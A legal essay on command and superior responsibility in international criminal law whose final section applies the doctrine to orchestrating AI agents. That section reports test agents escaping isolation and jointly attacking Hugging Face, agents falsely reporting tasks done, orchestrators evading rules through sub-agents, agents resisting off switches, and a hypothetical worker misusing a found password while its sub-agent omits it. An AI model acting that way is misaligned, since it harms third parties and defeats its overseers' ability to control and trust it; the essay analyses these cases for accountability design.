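The appeal judges had the better argument, because strictly requiring military means would have excluded almost every civilian outside a paramilitary force, including Musema, who had no cells or courts martial. But the looser test needs a limit, because a famous politician's letter might well start an investigation into any crime in the country. In 1999 the ICTY judges who tried the prison warden Zlatko Aleksovski held that a civilian's power to report crimes was enough only if his place in the hierarchy also obliged him to report them.

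Dario Kordić was a Bosnian Croat politician with, in the judges' words, "tremendous influence and power in Central Bosnia". He played an important part in military affairs and sometimes issued orders to the Bosnian Croat army. But he was outside its formal command structure, and in 2001 the trial judges acquitted him of command responsibility because they found that he had no authority to prevent its crimes or punish the soldiers who committed them. They still sentenced him to 25 years in prison because he had helped to plan, instigate and order crimes.

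Ljube Boškoski, Macedonia's interior minister in 2001, had the control that Kordić lacked. The ICTY judges found that he had the legal power to direct the police who attacked the village of Ljuboten, and could enforce that power "to the extent he chose". They acquitted him because the police had reported the deaths to the judicial authorities, which would normally have led to an investigation.

### Consciously disregarding information

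Under Article 28(b) of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove that a civilian superior knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The ICC has not yet convicted anyone under this provision, so its wording is the main guide to its meaning.

Conscious disregard seems to require three things. The information must point clearly to crimes by subordinates, which rules out most gossip. The superior must be aware of the information, or at least aware enough of it to avoid it, and he must choose to ignore it. Suppose the civilian director of a state prison receives a report entitled "Injuries to prisoners, night shift". If it sits unopened under a hundred other letters, he has only been careless, though a colonel in his place might be convicted because he should have known. If the director reads the title and puts the report in a drawer to avoid reading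 the rest, he has consciously disregarded it.

Kayishema's trial judges borrowed this standard for civilians in 1999, although the Rwanda tribunal's statute has only one standard for all superiors. They did not think a civilian should have to keep track of everything his subordinates did. The tribunal's appeal judges applied the statute's single standard in Bagilishema's case.

The usual justification for the easier standard is that armies are built to pass information upwards, while town halls and factories are not. This holds for many civilian superiors, but much less for an interior minister, who may receive a police summary every morning and have a larger staff than a colonel.

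The standard in Article 28(b) is also more lenient than the one Nuremberg judges applied to Karl Brandt, who held the highest medical rank under Hitler. They convicted him partly because he knew that doctors were experimenting on concentration camp prisoners and did not inquire adequately. Under Article 28(b), prosecutors would have to show that what he already knew clearly indicated that the experiments were criminal.

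### Crimes at work and after work

The second protection is that the crimes must concern "activities that were within the effective responsibility and control of the superior". A military commander has no equivalent defence, because soldiers remain subject to military discipline off duty, whereas a civilian employer's authority usually ends when employees finish work.

When prison guards beat prisoners on the night shift, the beatings clearly concern the director's responsibilities. What the same guards do at weekends with a militia that burns villages does not, even if the director knows about it and could sack them. The distinction is sensible, since employers would otherwise have to police their workers' private lives, but it leaves a gap, because dismissal might be the only penalty those guards would ever face.

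Musema's case would be difficult under this rule. His judges said that his legal authority covered employees on the factory's premises or doing their jobs elsewhere, but killing people on Gitwa Hill was not part of those jobs. Prosecutors at the ICC would probably argue that he was responsible for how employees used the factory's vehicles and uniforms. That argument works for a driver who carried attackers in a company truck, but is weaker for a tea packer who walked to the hill in his own clothes.

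### When is a minister a military commander?

A civilian loses both protections if he was "effectively acting as a military commander", because Article 28(a) then applies to him. In 2009 the pre-trial judges in Bemba's case explained that this covers people whom the law has not appointed as commanders, but who control a rebel group or a government force, such as armed police, through a chain of command. The trial judges later treated Bemba, a party leader, as one of these people.

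Which test applies to a minister depends on what he does. A defence minister who sets budgets and answers questions in parliament is a civilian superior at most. One who approves targets, receives battle reports and can remove a general mid-operation looks much more like a commander. On the 2009 reading, an interior minister who directs armed police in a siege might also qualify as one. That would be fair, because he would have the sources of information that justify the stricter standard.

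### The pending warrants

The ICC has issued warrants for at least seven people on the basis, partly or wholly, that they failed as superiors.

| Suspect and post at the time | Date of warrant | Crimes linked to a failure as a superior |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin, president of Russia | 17 March 2023 | Unlawful deportation and transfer of children from occupied Ukraine |
| Sergei Kobylash, long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, Black Sea Fleet | 5 March 2024 | Missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system |
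| Sergei Shoigu, defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff | 24 June 2024 | Missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel, and Yoav Gallant, defence minister | 21 November 2024 | Two attacks on civilians in Gaza |

The judges needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" that each suspect was responsible, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. The Russians are also accused of committing the crimes through or together with others, and the four military suspects are accused of ordering them. Netanyahu and Gallant are accused of jointly using starvation as a method of warfare and of crimes against humanity. For the two attacks, they are accused only as civilian superiors. According to Israelinfo's *Почти невыездной премьер*, the judges believed that the two men could have prevented the attacks and did nothing.

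The judges treated Gallant as a civilian but seem to have treated Shoigu, also a defence minister, as a military commander. Nordot, a Japanese news platform, reports that the judges held Shoigu responsible for ordering the strikes or failing to control "forces under their command", meaning his and Gerasimov's, which is the language of the military paragraph. Shoigu held a general's rank, and *ICC Issues Arrest Warrant for Gens. Shoigu and Gerasimov* (2024), from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that he set the main objectives and tasks for the troops. But Israeli law also makes the chief of staff subordinate to the defence minister, and the reasons for treating Gallant as a civilian are not public because the Israeli warrants are secret. The judges also used the civilian paragraph for Putin, although he is his country's supreme commander. This may be because the alleged crimes involved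 civilian officials as well as soldiers.

The choice could matter a great deal at a trial, because the alleged crime in Gaza is *intentionally* attacking civilians. A minister can read that a strike killed thirty civilians without knowing that anyone meant to attack them. Under Article 28(b), prosecutors would need to show that he knew the attack was intentional or ignored information that clearly indicated it. If the judges decided that Gallant had effectively acted as a commander, proof that he should have known would be enough.

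Russia denies targeting civilians and says Ukraine's energy infrastructure is a legitimate military target, according to The Star's *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia's Shoigu and Gerasimov* (2024). If that were true of every strike and the harm to civilians were proportionate, there would be no underlying crime and so no superior responsibility. The judges thought the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive even where an installation was a military target. Russia also objects that it never joined the court, but Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory, whoever commits them.

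Fakti's *Russia asks Netherlands to hand over ICC chief* reports that in December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced nine current and former ICC officials in their absence to between three and a half and 15 years in prison. In October 2026, Russia asked the Netherlands and other countries to extradite them.

Israel denies the crimes and disputes the court's authority over its nationals, since it is not a member. The court issued the warrants on the basis of Palestine's membership. The JNS opinion article *The court that forgot the law* sets out the main objections, which are that Palestine's statehood is disputed, that the Oslo Accords gave the Palestinian Authority no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis that it could pass on to the court, that Israel's own courts work, and that a serving prime minister has immunity. ICC judges rejected the immunity argument in the earlier case of Sudan's president,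 Omar al-Bashir. The argument about Israel's courts also matters under Article 28, because a superior who refers a suspected crime to authorities that genuinely investigate it may have done his duty.

In April 2025 the appeal judges sent the question of jurisdiction back to the pre-trial judges, who they said had not dealt properly with Israel's argument, according to JURIST's *ICC appeals court orders pretrial chamber to reconsider Israel’s jurisdictional challenge*. They left the warrants in force. In December 2025 they ruled by three votes to two that prosecutors did not have to notify Israel again before investigating events after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israel's foreign ministry complained of a "razor-thin majority". In September 2026, with two Israeli appeals still undecided, the deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan said that "the case is still proceeding", according to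 Tehran Times' *ICC refuses to withdraw arrest warrant against Netanyahu* (2026).

The United States, which objects to the warrants for the Israelis, imposed sanctions on the whole court on 9 October 2026. In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders jointly declared that the court should not abuse its jurisdiction. Two years after the judges issued the warrants, neither Netanyahu nor Gallant had appeared in court. That September, Netanyahu had flown to New York through the airspace of Greece, Italy and France, all ICC members, according to Hindustan Times' *Over France, into Manhattan*.

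*When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argued in August that the prosecutors should ask judges to confirm the charges against the two men, because this was probably the only way to answer claims that the evidence is weak. The court can hold a confirmation hearing without a suspect who has evaded arrest, but it cannot hold a trial without him. The hearing would therefore test the evidence against the two men as superiors without producing a verdict.

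## How far through a chain of command does liability reach?

A superior can be liable for crimes committed at any level below him, so a minister or senior general can be held responsible when soldiers many ranks down kill prisoners. Several superiors can be liable for the same crime, but prosecutors must prove control, knowledge and failure to act separately for each of them.

Naser Orić, the commander in Srebrenica, argued that his link to the people who beat and killed Serb prisoners there was "too remote". The ICTY appeal judges replied in 2008 that it makes no legal difference whether effective control passes through intermediate officers. The number of intermediate officers still matters as evidence, because orders and reports can get lost between them.

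In 2013 the judges who tried Jadranko Prlić and five other Bosnian Croat leaders held that one superior's guilt does not relieve another of responsibility. Lawyers for one of them, General Milivoj Petković, had argued that two parallel chains of command made it impossible to say who controlled the perpetrators. According to extracts published by Case Matrix Network, the judges rejected this argument and said that responsibility applies to every commander in the chain who had effective control.

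A parallel chain of command can still help a defendant on the facts, as in the case of Colonel Blagojević, who commanded a Bosnian Serb brigade near Srebrenica in July 1995. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Vidoje Blagojević and Dragan Jokić* (2007), the appeal judges accepted that he lacked effective control over Momir Nikolić, the head of the brigade's security section. The army's Main Staff ran such sections centrally, and senior officers were in the area giving orders. Prosecutors had argued that Blagojević could at least have started proceedings against Nikolić, and that power can be enough to show effective control. The appeal judges never explained why he could not have done so, which makes the ruling a poor guide for other commanders whose superiors bypass them.

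### The report that stopped at brigade

Suppose a platoon shoots twelve prisoners one evening. The platoon belongs to a battalion, the battalion to a brigade and the brigade to a corps, and each commander's orders normally reach the platoon. The battalion commander hears of the shooting that night and disarms the platoon. The next day he sends the brigade a report with the soldiers' names. The brigade commander reads the report and locks it in his desk, and nobody tells the corps commander.

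| Officer | What he knew | What he could have done | Likely result at the ICTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion commander | Nothing beforehand; everything by Tuesday night | Disarm the men, secure the evidence, report them | Not liable, because he did what he could |
| Brigade commander | Everything from Wednesday | Have the men arrested and send the file to the military prosecutor | Liable for failing to punish |
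| Corps commander | Nothing | Order an investigation, if he had known | Not liable |

None of the three is liable for failing to prevent the shooting, because none of them had any warning of it. But if the brigade commander gives the platoon its weapons back and it shoots nine more prisoners on Saturday, he is also liable for failing to prevent the second shooting. The battalion commander can no longer rely on Wednesday's report, because he can see that it achieved nothing. If he leaves the same men in charge of prisoners, he may share liability for the nine deaths.

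The corps commander's liability depends on what information reached him by other routes. If the weekly list of prisoners sent to his headquarters shows that twelve have disappeared without a transfer, a court might find that he had reason to know, even if he never looked at the list. At the ICC, prosecutors could also ask why the brigade commander was his only source. Once he learns of the shooting, he can order an investigation, but he should not leave it to the brigade commander who hid the report.

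### Names, units and outsiders

Prosecutors do not have to name the soldiers at the quarry. The Blagojević appeal judges agreed that a superior need not know exactly which of his subordinates committed a crime. IRMCT's *Knowledge of the subordinates' identities* also includes a 2017 ruling from the Prlić appeal that lets judges identify perpetrators by category in relation to a particular crime site. "The platoon guarding the quarry on Tuesday" is therefore precise enough, but "soldiers in the area" is too vague if troops from another corps were also there, because the killers might have belonged to that corps.

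Prosecutors must still prove that guilty subordinates existed. In Orić's case, the trial judges repeatedly discussed the duties of the military police, who held the prisoners. But for the relevant months they identified only the unit's commander, Atif Krdžić, and his deputy, and did not say what the deputy had done. On appeal, the prosecutors argued that unnamed military policemen had aided the crimes. The appeal judges rejected this argument because the trial judges had never found that any such men were involved.

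Soldiers lent to a commander for an operation count as his subordinates if he effectively controls them at the time. Merely being able to stop people does not make them his subordinates, as the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges confirmed in the case of the former army chief Augustin Bizimungu. A colonel who could have blocked the road to a rival militia is therefore not its superior, but he may have to answer for his own men if they let the militia through knowing what it was going to do.

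### When subordinates help other people's killers

The ICTY's Statute refers to acts "committed by a subordinate". In the 2007 Blagojević appeal, the judges interpreted this to include planning, instigating, ordering and aiding crimes, noting that the Statute uses "commit" in this broad sense elsewhere. They also relied on Additional Protocol I, whose purpose is to protect victims of war, and could not accept that its drafters meant to let commanders ignore soldiers who helped to kill. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges adopted this reading in Ferdinand Nahimana's case later that year, and the ICTY's appeal judges repeated it in the Orić case. IRMCT's *Acts of subordinates that do not amount to committing* reproduces the passages from all three judgments.

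Helping with a killing is harder to prove than carrying it out, because prosecutors must show that the help had a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper knew it assisted the killers. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men after taking Srebrenica. Members of Blagojević's brigade separated men from their families, guarded them and escorted buses to detention sites in Zvornik. The trial judges found that these acts, taken together, substantially helped the killers. But they could not find that the brigade's members had committed the mass executions, even in the broad sense of "committed", so they acquitted Blagojević of responsibility for the executions as a superior.

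The prosecutors argued that the men must have known what was coming, because some had seen prisoners' belongings and identity papers burning and two had moved a friend from a bus full of men to one with women and children. Others had been around the Kravica warehouse at about the time when the killers executed some 1,000 men there. The appeal judges answered that the burning might have been meant to humiliate the prisoners, and that the two soldiers might have feared only that their friend would be beaten or held for a long time. Dragomir Zekić, one of the brigade's battalion commanders, testified, "I know that genocide was committed in Kravica," but the prosecutors had not established when he came to that conclusion.

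The trial judges had also found that members of the brigade helped to bury the Kravica dead on 14 July, the same day that others escorted prisoners to Zvornik. The men who buried the bodies knew about the killings by then. But a soldier is a guilty subordinate only if he both knew about the killings and helped with them. A commander is therefore harder to convict when different soldiers each do a small part of the work. Blagojević remained convicted of aiding other crimes. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Vidoje Blagojević and Dragan Jokić*, the appeal judges reduced his sentence to 15 years after reversing his conviction for complicity in genocide.

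### Why the judges acquitted Orić

The trial judges sentenced Orić to two years in prison for failing to prevent crimes against Serb prisoners in the winter of 1992–93. Guards beat the prisoners at the police station and at a second building behind the town hall, and sometimes let in outsiders who beat them too. Several prisoners died.

The chain between Orić and the beatings was long. He controlled the military police, commanded by Krdžić, through his chief of staff. The trial judges reasoned that the military police had a duty to protect its prisoners, so Krdžić, as its head, was "ultimately responsible" for what happened to them. The judges did not find that the guards belonged to the military police or that Krdžić controlled them in any other way.

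The appeal judges asked what crime Krdžić had committed, and could not find an answer in the trial judgment. He could not be guilty as the guards' superior, since nobody had proved that he controlled them. Tacit encouragement did not fit either, because in earlier cases the accused had been present, whereas the trial judges had emphasised Krdžić's "conspicuous absence". The prosecutors' best theory was that he had aided the crimes by doing nothing. On that theory, the trial judges needed to find that:

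1. Krdžić had a legal duty to protect the prisoners;
2. his neglect substantially helped the people who beat them;
3. he knew that it helped them;
4. Orić knew or had reason to know of Krdžić's criminal conduct;
5. Orić had effective control over Krdžić and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures.

The trial judges found that Orić had the required duty and control but failed to act. They described the effect of Krdžić's neglect only by saying that his absence "coincide[d]" with more killings. They also concluded that only wilful blindness could have kept Krdžić unaware of what was happening, but they did not ask whether he knew that his inaction assisted the crimes.

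The trial judges had also examined whether Orić knew of the beatings and killings, but not whether he knew what Krdžić was doing. The prosecutors argued that in a prison these are "one and the same", because nobody can attack a prisoner in a locked cell without help from the person at the door. The appeal judges replied that Krdžić was not the person at the door, and that prisoners might have attacked one another or the guards might merely have been negligent. Orić also knew that Krdžić's predecessor had lost the post, a change apparently meant to solve the earlier problems.

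The first error was serious, because Orić could not be liable as a superior without a guilty subordinate. The distinction about knowledge is correct in law, but less convincing on these facts. A commander who knows that prisoners have died in custody has good reason to ask whether the officer in charge is doing his job, and a change of officer does not remove that reason if the commander never checks the results. The trial judges might reasonably have decided the question against Orić if they had addressed it.

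The prosecutors also tried to save the conviction by arguing that Orić controlled the guards directly. The appeal judges refused to consider this, mainly because the indictment had not clearly alleged it. Neither side asked for a retrial. The judges had invited the prosecutors to point to evidence of Krdžić's guilt and of Orić's knowledge of it, and found that the prosecutors had not done so. They acquitted Orić but said they had "no doubt" that grave crimes had taken place. IWPR's *Oric Acquitted in Appeals Hearing* reports mixed reactions in Bosnia and Serbia.

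### Crimes "committed by forces"

Article 28 of the Rome Statute does not limit how many ranks may separate a commander from the perpetrators. In 2009 the pre-trial judges in the Bemba case treated the power to send lower-level units into battle as one sign of effective control.

Command responsibility may be narrower at the ICC when subordinates only helped with a crime. Article 28 concerns crimes "committed by forces" under a commander's control, and Article 25 lists committing a crime separately from ordering or aiding it. A defence lawyer could argue that Article 28 therefore covers only soldiers who commit crimes themselves. The Blagojević ruling would not fully answer this, because its judges were interpreting a different statute. But Article 25 also uses "commits" more loosely, where it provides that a person who commits a crime is individually responsible, and the reasons for making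 commanders control soldiers who help killers are the same in both courts. Bemba's case did not test the argument, because his soldiers committed the murders, rapes and looting themselves.

The ICC's narrower rule on aiding may matter more. If a military policeman hands prisoners to a militia only to empty his crowded cells, knowing the militia will kill them, he may not be guilty of aiding murder at the ICC. If he is guilty of no crime, his commander is not liable under Article 28. Prosecutors would probably rely instead on the rule about contributing to a group's crime, under which knowing of the group's intention can be enough.

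### One failure on top of another

The trial judges had convicted Orić of failing to ensure that the military police prevented the beatings. Critics of such verdicts can fairly object that with each step up the chain of command, the accused is further from the violence and has less influence over it. On this view, a court could keep moving up the chain and convict every superior in the army who might have inquired further.

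The number of failures between a superior and a crime is a poor measure of blame, however. A prison commander who deliberately leaves the cells open to a mob may be as guilty as a man in the mob, and a general who learns of it and does nothing has made his own choice. If liability stopped at the first failure, a general could avoid it by giving his prisoners to an officer who let civilians guard them. Prosecutors must also prove control, knowledge and inadequate measures for each superior, which limits how far liability can spread, as Orić's acquittal shows.

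The objection is stronger if every superior in the chain was merely careless. Suppose a brigade commander should have discovered a massacre but did not, and the corps commander should have noticed that the brigade commander was not looking. Convicting the corps commander would make him responsible for murder because he negligently missed another commander's negligence. The Orić appeal judges noted that the trial judges had never considered whether one superior's liability could rest on another's. The appeal judges' own rule covers subordinates who plan, instigate, order, commit or aid crimes, and does not mention subordinates who are liable only as superiors.

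Prosecutors seldom need that extra step, because the soldiers who did the killing are normally the corps commander's subordinates too. The step would matter most for a corps commander who took over after the massacre. The ICTY does not hold him responsible for failing to punish the earlier killings. But if a brigade commander is still hiding them, the brigade commander's failure continues under the new corps commander, and a prosecutor could try to charge the corps commander with tolerating it. If judges accepted that charge, they would largely undo the ICTY's rule on new commanders without overruling it.

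## What does the doctrine offer for AI agents that direct other agents?

Command responsibility does not legally apply to AI agents, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a program cannot commit one. Lawmakers can still use it as a model for holding people and firms answerable for the agents they deploy, and developers can use it to design an agent that treats its sub-agents' actions as its own concern.

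An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and take steps towards a goal without a human approving each one. Some systems arrange agents in layers. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes an orchestrating agent that divides up a task, manager agents that share out the pieces and worker agents that carry them out. The survey lists a "clear chain of command" among the design's merits and predicts that it will simplify accountability, but it can do so only if someone at the top has to answer for what the worker agents do.

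### Weapons that choose their own targets

An older debate concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and operators cannot predict what the machines will do. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) contend that systems of many agents widen the gap into an "accountability chasm".

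*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and AI, maintains that people must remain responsible. It cites an argument that commanders must retain "meaningful human control" over weapons that pick targets, but notes that academics disagree about what such control involves. It also cites legal work on command responsibility as a source of clear requirements for these teams.

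The doctrine closes less of the gap than this suggests. Suppose a lieutenant launches a drone that picks its own targets, and it kills nine villagers after misclassifying them as fighters. His colonel knew that the drone often made such mistakes. If the lieutenant did not mean to attack civilians, there may be no underlying crime, and then the colonel is not liable as a superior. If the lieutenant knew that the drone could not tell villagers from fighters, he may be guilty of a war crime, and the colonel who let him launch it may be liable too. Prosecutors therefore need a guilty human below the colonel, or proof that the colonel himself committed a crime by choosing to use the weapon.

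States have not agreed on rules for autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries wanted to negotiate limits on machines that kill without human control or accountability, but the United States, Russia and other big arms producers opposed firm commitments. On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed only to two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

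### Who commanded the agents that attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Some 1,200 of them made contact, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had thought beforehand that one agent might have created several sub-agents. The investigators instead found separate agents that had formed large teams.

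One of these agents became an important coordinator, although nobody had appointed it. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, it issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those posted while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. Records from a sample of 30 agents show that nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

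The coordinator could be a superior without an appointment, as Zdravko Mucić was at the Čelebići camp, but an ICTY judge would require effective control. The figures show only that the coordinator handed out work and that other agents took it up, not that it could stop them or take away their tools. On that evidence it looks more like a ringleader than a superior. In a human case, prosecutors would probably charge such a person with ordering the crime or taking part in a common plan. OpenAI is a better candidate for the superior because it was running the agents and could shut them down.

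California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The suit does not rely on command responsibility, but its allegations similarly concern what OpenAI knew and what measures it took. On knowledge, Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the state attorney general as calling the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. On measures, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports an allegation that, in a later episode on 20 September, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its test environment, but the run went on for another two hours before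 human reviewers intervened.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Only incidents before July would help show that OpenAI had notice of the risk. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

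### Should firms pay without fault?

Mukherjee and Chang show how responsibility can disappear even without an attack. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because in law they are property. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the agent's observable features, such as its safety design, as evidence of fault by the people who built and used it.

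*Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from agency law, the rules on people who act on behalf of others. It suggests that a comparable rule could impose liability on those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. But it questions whether requiring the harm to be foreseeable suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in well-publicised cases, so in the paper's view a deployer "knows or ought to know" of this kind of harm. It makes the same argument about company directors whose staff use agents without approval. This standard is closer to the Rome Statute's "should have known" than to the ICTY's rule, because a firm could be liable even if nothing had warned it about its own agents.

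They leave open whether whoever is responsible for an orchestrating agent should be strictly liable for the whole swarm below it, but warn that firms with no practical way to manage or insure that risk might stop using agents. Command responsibility is a poor guide here because the main objection to strict liability for commanders, that it would imprison people who were not at fault, is much weaker when a firm that profits from its agents has to compensate the people they harm.

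Roman law may offer a closer model. Mukherjee and Chang recall that a master was fully liable for a deal his slave made on his orders. For other deals connected with a fund he had entrusted to the slave, he was liable only up to the fund's value. A legislature could similarly cap a firm's liability for acts by its AI agents that it did not order, though such a cap suits trading debts better than the harm from an attack that shuts down a hospital.

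### Breaking a rule through another agent

Suppose a developer forbids an orchestrating agent from opening files without permission. If the rule covers only what the agent does itself, the orchestrator can obey it and still get a file's contents by creating a sub-agent that opens the file.

An orchestrator can come to break the rule through a sub-agent without planning to evade it. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes an orchestrator that creates sub-agents as needed and calls them as tools. It can learn from past tasks how to divide the work, and its objective weighs performance against cost. If using the forbidden file is the cheapest way to finish a task, and the orchestrator isn't penalised for the sub-agent's breach, this kind of training could favour breaking the rule.

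Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) stated an early version of the problem in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. Among other conditions, they require that any new agents it creates be corrigible too. Otherwise an agent that accepts its own off switch could leave behind others without one.

The researchers tested the idea on a simple mathematical agent that maximizes its expected score. It scores points for its ordinary task or, if someone presses the off switch, for shutting down. The agent gains by stopping people from pressing the switch if shutting down is worth too little, and by getting them to press it if shutting down is worth too much. Making the two outcomes equally valuable removes both incentives in the simplest case, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to build off switches into its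 sub-agents. The researchers knew of no solution that met all their conditions.

They also considered penalising the agent for building others without off switches, but thought this generally unsatisfactory. An agent whose goals still favour the forbidden result has a reason to look for something just outside the definition of a new agent, such as an ordinary program that does the same work.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Nayebi, claims the first complete solution within a formal model. The agent has five goals in strict order of priority, with deferring to humans first, keeping the off switch working second, and the task last. Within this model, Nayebi proves a limit on how likely the agent is to break the conditions, even when it creates other agents and has learned its goals imperfectly. In the one-step version of the model, the best policy is always to wait for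 a human's approval before acting. If the same is true of agents that create others, a firm running sixty of them would need people to approve every step, which would remove much of the reason for using them.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, takes the opposing view. He starts from the principle that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. In his view, each autonomous agent is responsible for its own choices, and the owner has ultimate responsibility for its agents. Much of this is compatible with command responsibility, which does not require a superior to guarantee how subordinates behave. The two positions differ more over agents that an orchestrator creates. Burgess compares artificial agents to a cloned human, who is not the responsibility of the original. But an orchestrator may have written the new agent's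 instructions, chosen its tools and kept the power to switch it off, none of which the original human did for the clone.

An orchestrator could meet the condition that its sub-agents stay correctable and still ignore everything they do. Command responsibility also requires a superior to act on warnings.

### One orchestrator, ten sub-agents and fifty workers

A travel firm asks an orchestrating agent to update its hotel listings in ten countries. The orchestrator creates a sub-agent for each country, and each sub-agent creates five workers. One of the workers for Portugal finds a hotel chain's password in the firm's old emails and uses it to read bookings that the firm has no right to see. The sub-agent for Portugal reports that the task is complete.

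The orchestrator has effective control over an agent if it can restrict or halt that agent, directly or through the layer in between. If halting the Portuguese sub-agent leaves its five workers running, the orchestrator does not control them, even if the system diagram places them under it.

The orchestrator's supervisory duties begin before anything goes wrong. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate, sub-agents inherit their parent's tools and permissions for the task unless a configuration file overrides this. Under the same default, if the travel firm's orchestrator could search the old emails, all sixty agents below it could too. The orchestrator should have withheld that access from agents that only needed to edit listings.

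*SARC* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent has only the authority that every agent above it in the chain also has. For an agent k steps down a chain from p₀ to pₖ, this is written:

authₖ = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

The symbol ∩ means "what both have in common", so each new layer can narrow the authority but never widen it. The firm had no right to use the hotel chain's password, so it could not pass that right down. But the formula only defines what a worker is allowed to do, and the worker in Portugal used the password without permission. So the orchestrator also needs some way to block or stop a worker.

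An orchestrator gets notice of its subordinate agents' conduct from logs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes an auditable record with one entry for each handoff between agents. An orchestrator that can open such a record is in the same position as the colonel with an unread report on his desk, but it has less excuse for not reading, because a program can read logs much faster than he can.

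The orchestrator should not rely on the sub-agent's own report. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents in a live test environment. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The orchestrator therefore needs to compare the Portuguese report with a record of which systems the workers opened.

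Once it finds the breach, the orchestrator should halt the worker, cut off access to the password, preserve the log and tell a human at the firm. It should also check whether any of the other 49 workers did the same. It should not leave the inquiry to the Portuguese sub-agent, which omitted the breach from its report. Only the human can decide whether to inform the hotel chain.

Orchestrators will often inherit agents from earlier work. *MS-Eval* instructs orchestrators to prefer resuming a sub-agent that already has the relevant context, so a new orchestrator might take over the Portuguese worker a day after the worker used the password. The ICTY would not hold a new commander responsible for a subordinate's earlier act, but a developer can require the new orchestrator to check the logs of any agent it takes over.

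The table gives four harder cases. The last column is a suggestion for developers.

| What the orchestrator finds | Position of a commander in a similar case | Possible design rule |
|---|---|---|
| The Portuguese workers' logs are missing | The ICTY might find that he had no notice | Treat the gap as a warning and halt the workers |
| A worker has copied itself to a computer the orchestrator cannot reach | He lacks effective control over the copy | Tell a human at once; do not break into the computer |
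| Another firm's agent is reading the same bookings | He has no duty, because it is not his subordinate | Tell a human and do nothing else |
| The human does not answer | Reporting to the right authority may be enough | Keep the worker halted until someone answers |

The second and third cases show why it is useful to limit the duty to agents under effective control. If an agent had to prevent every wrong it discovered, it would have a reason to seize control of other people's agents and computers. ICTY appeal judges did not expect General Hadžihasanović to storm the El Mujahedin detachment's camp, and developers have an even stronger reason not to let their agents attack other people's systems.

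An AI agent's duty to report wrongdoing by other agents should be wider than its duty to stop it. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous online explainer that draws on METR's work, states that METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to warn a human. It quotes records in which three agents raised the question of whether to do so. A rule copied exactly from command responsibility would have required an agent to give a warning only if it controlled the others.

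### No crime, no prison and no judge

Developers need a substitute for the underlying crime. The obvious one is any act that the orchestrator may not carry out itself, which covers the Portuguese password. It works less well when many individually harmless acts add up to harm. If all fifty workers query a small hotel's website at once, the site may crash, although each worker sent one lawful request. Prosecutors had a similar difficulty with Colonel Blagojević's brigade at Srebrenica. The orchestrator may be the only agent that can see the total, so the rule has to cover the combined effect of its sub-agents' work.

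Punishment does not carry over to AI agents either. Soldiers may hold back because they fear prison or have seen comrades punished. A worker agent may be gone once its task is finished, and halting it teaches the other 49 agents nothing. Developers do have one advantage over armies, because correcting the underlying model can change every later copy, but they can do this only if someone reports the failure to them.

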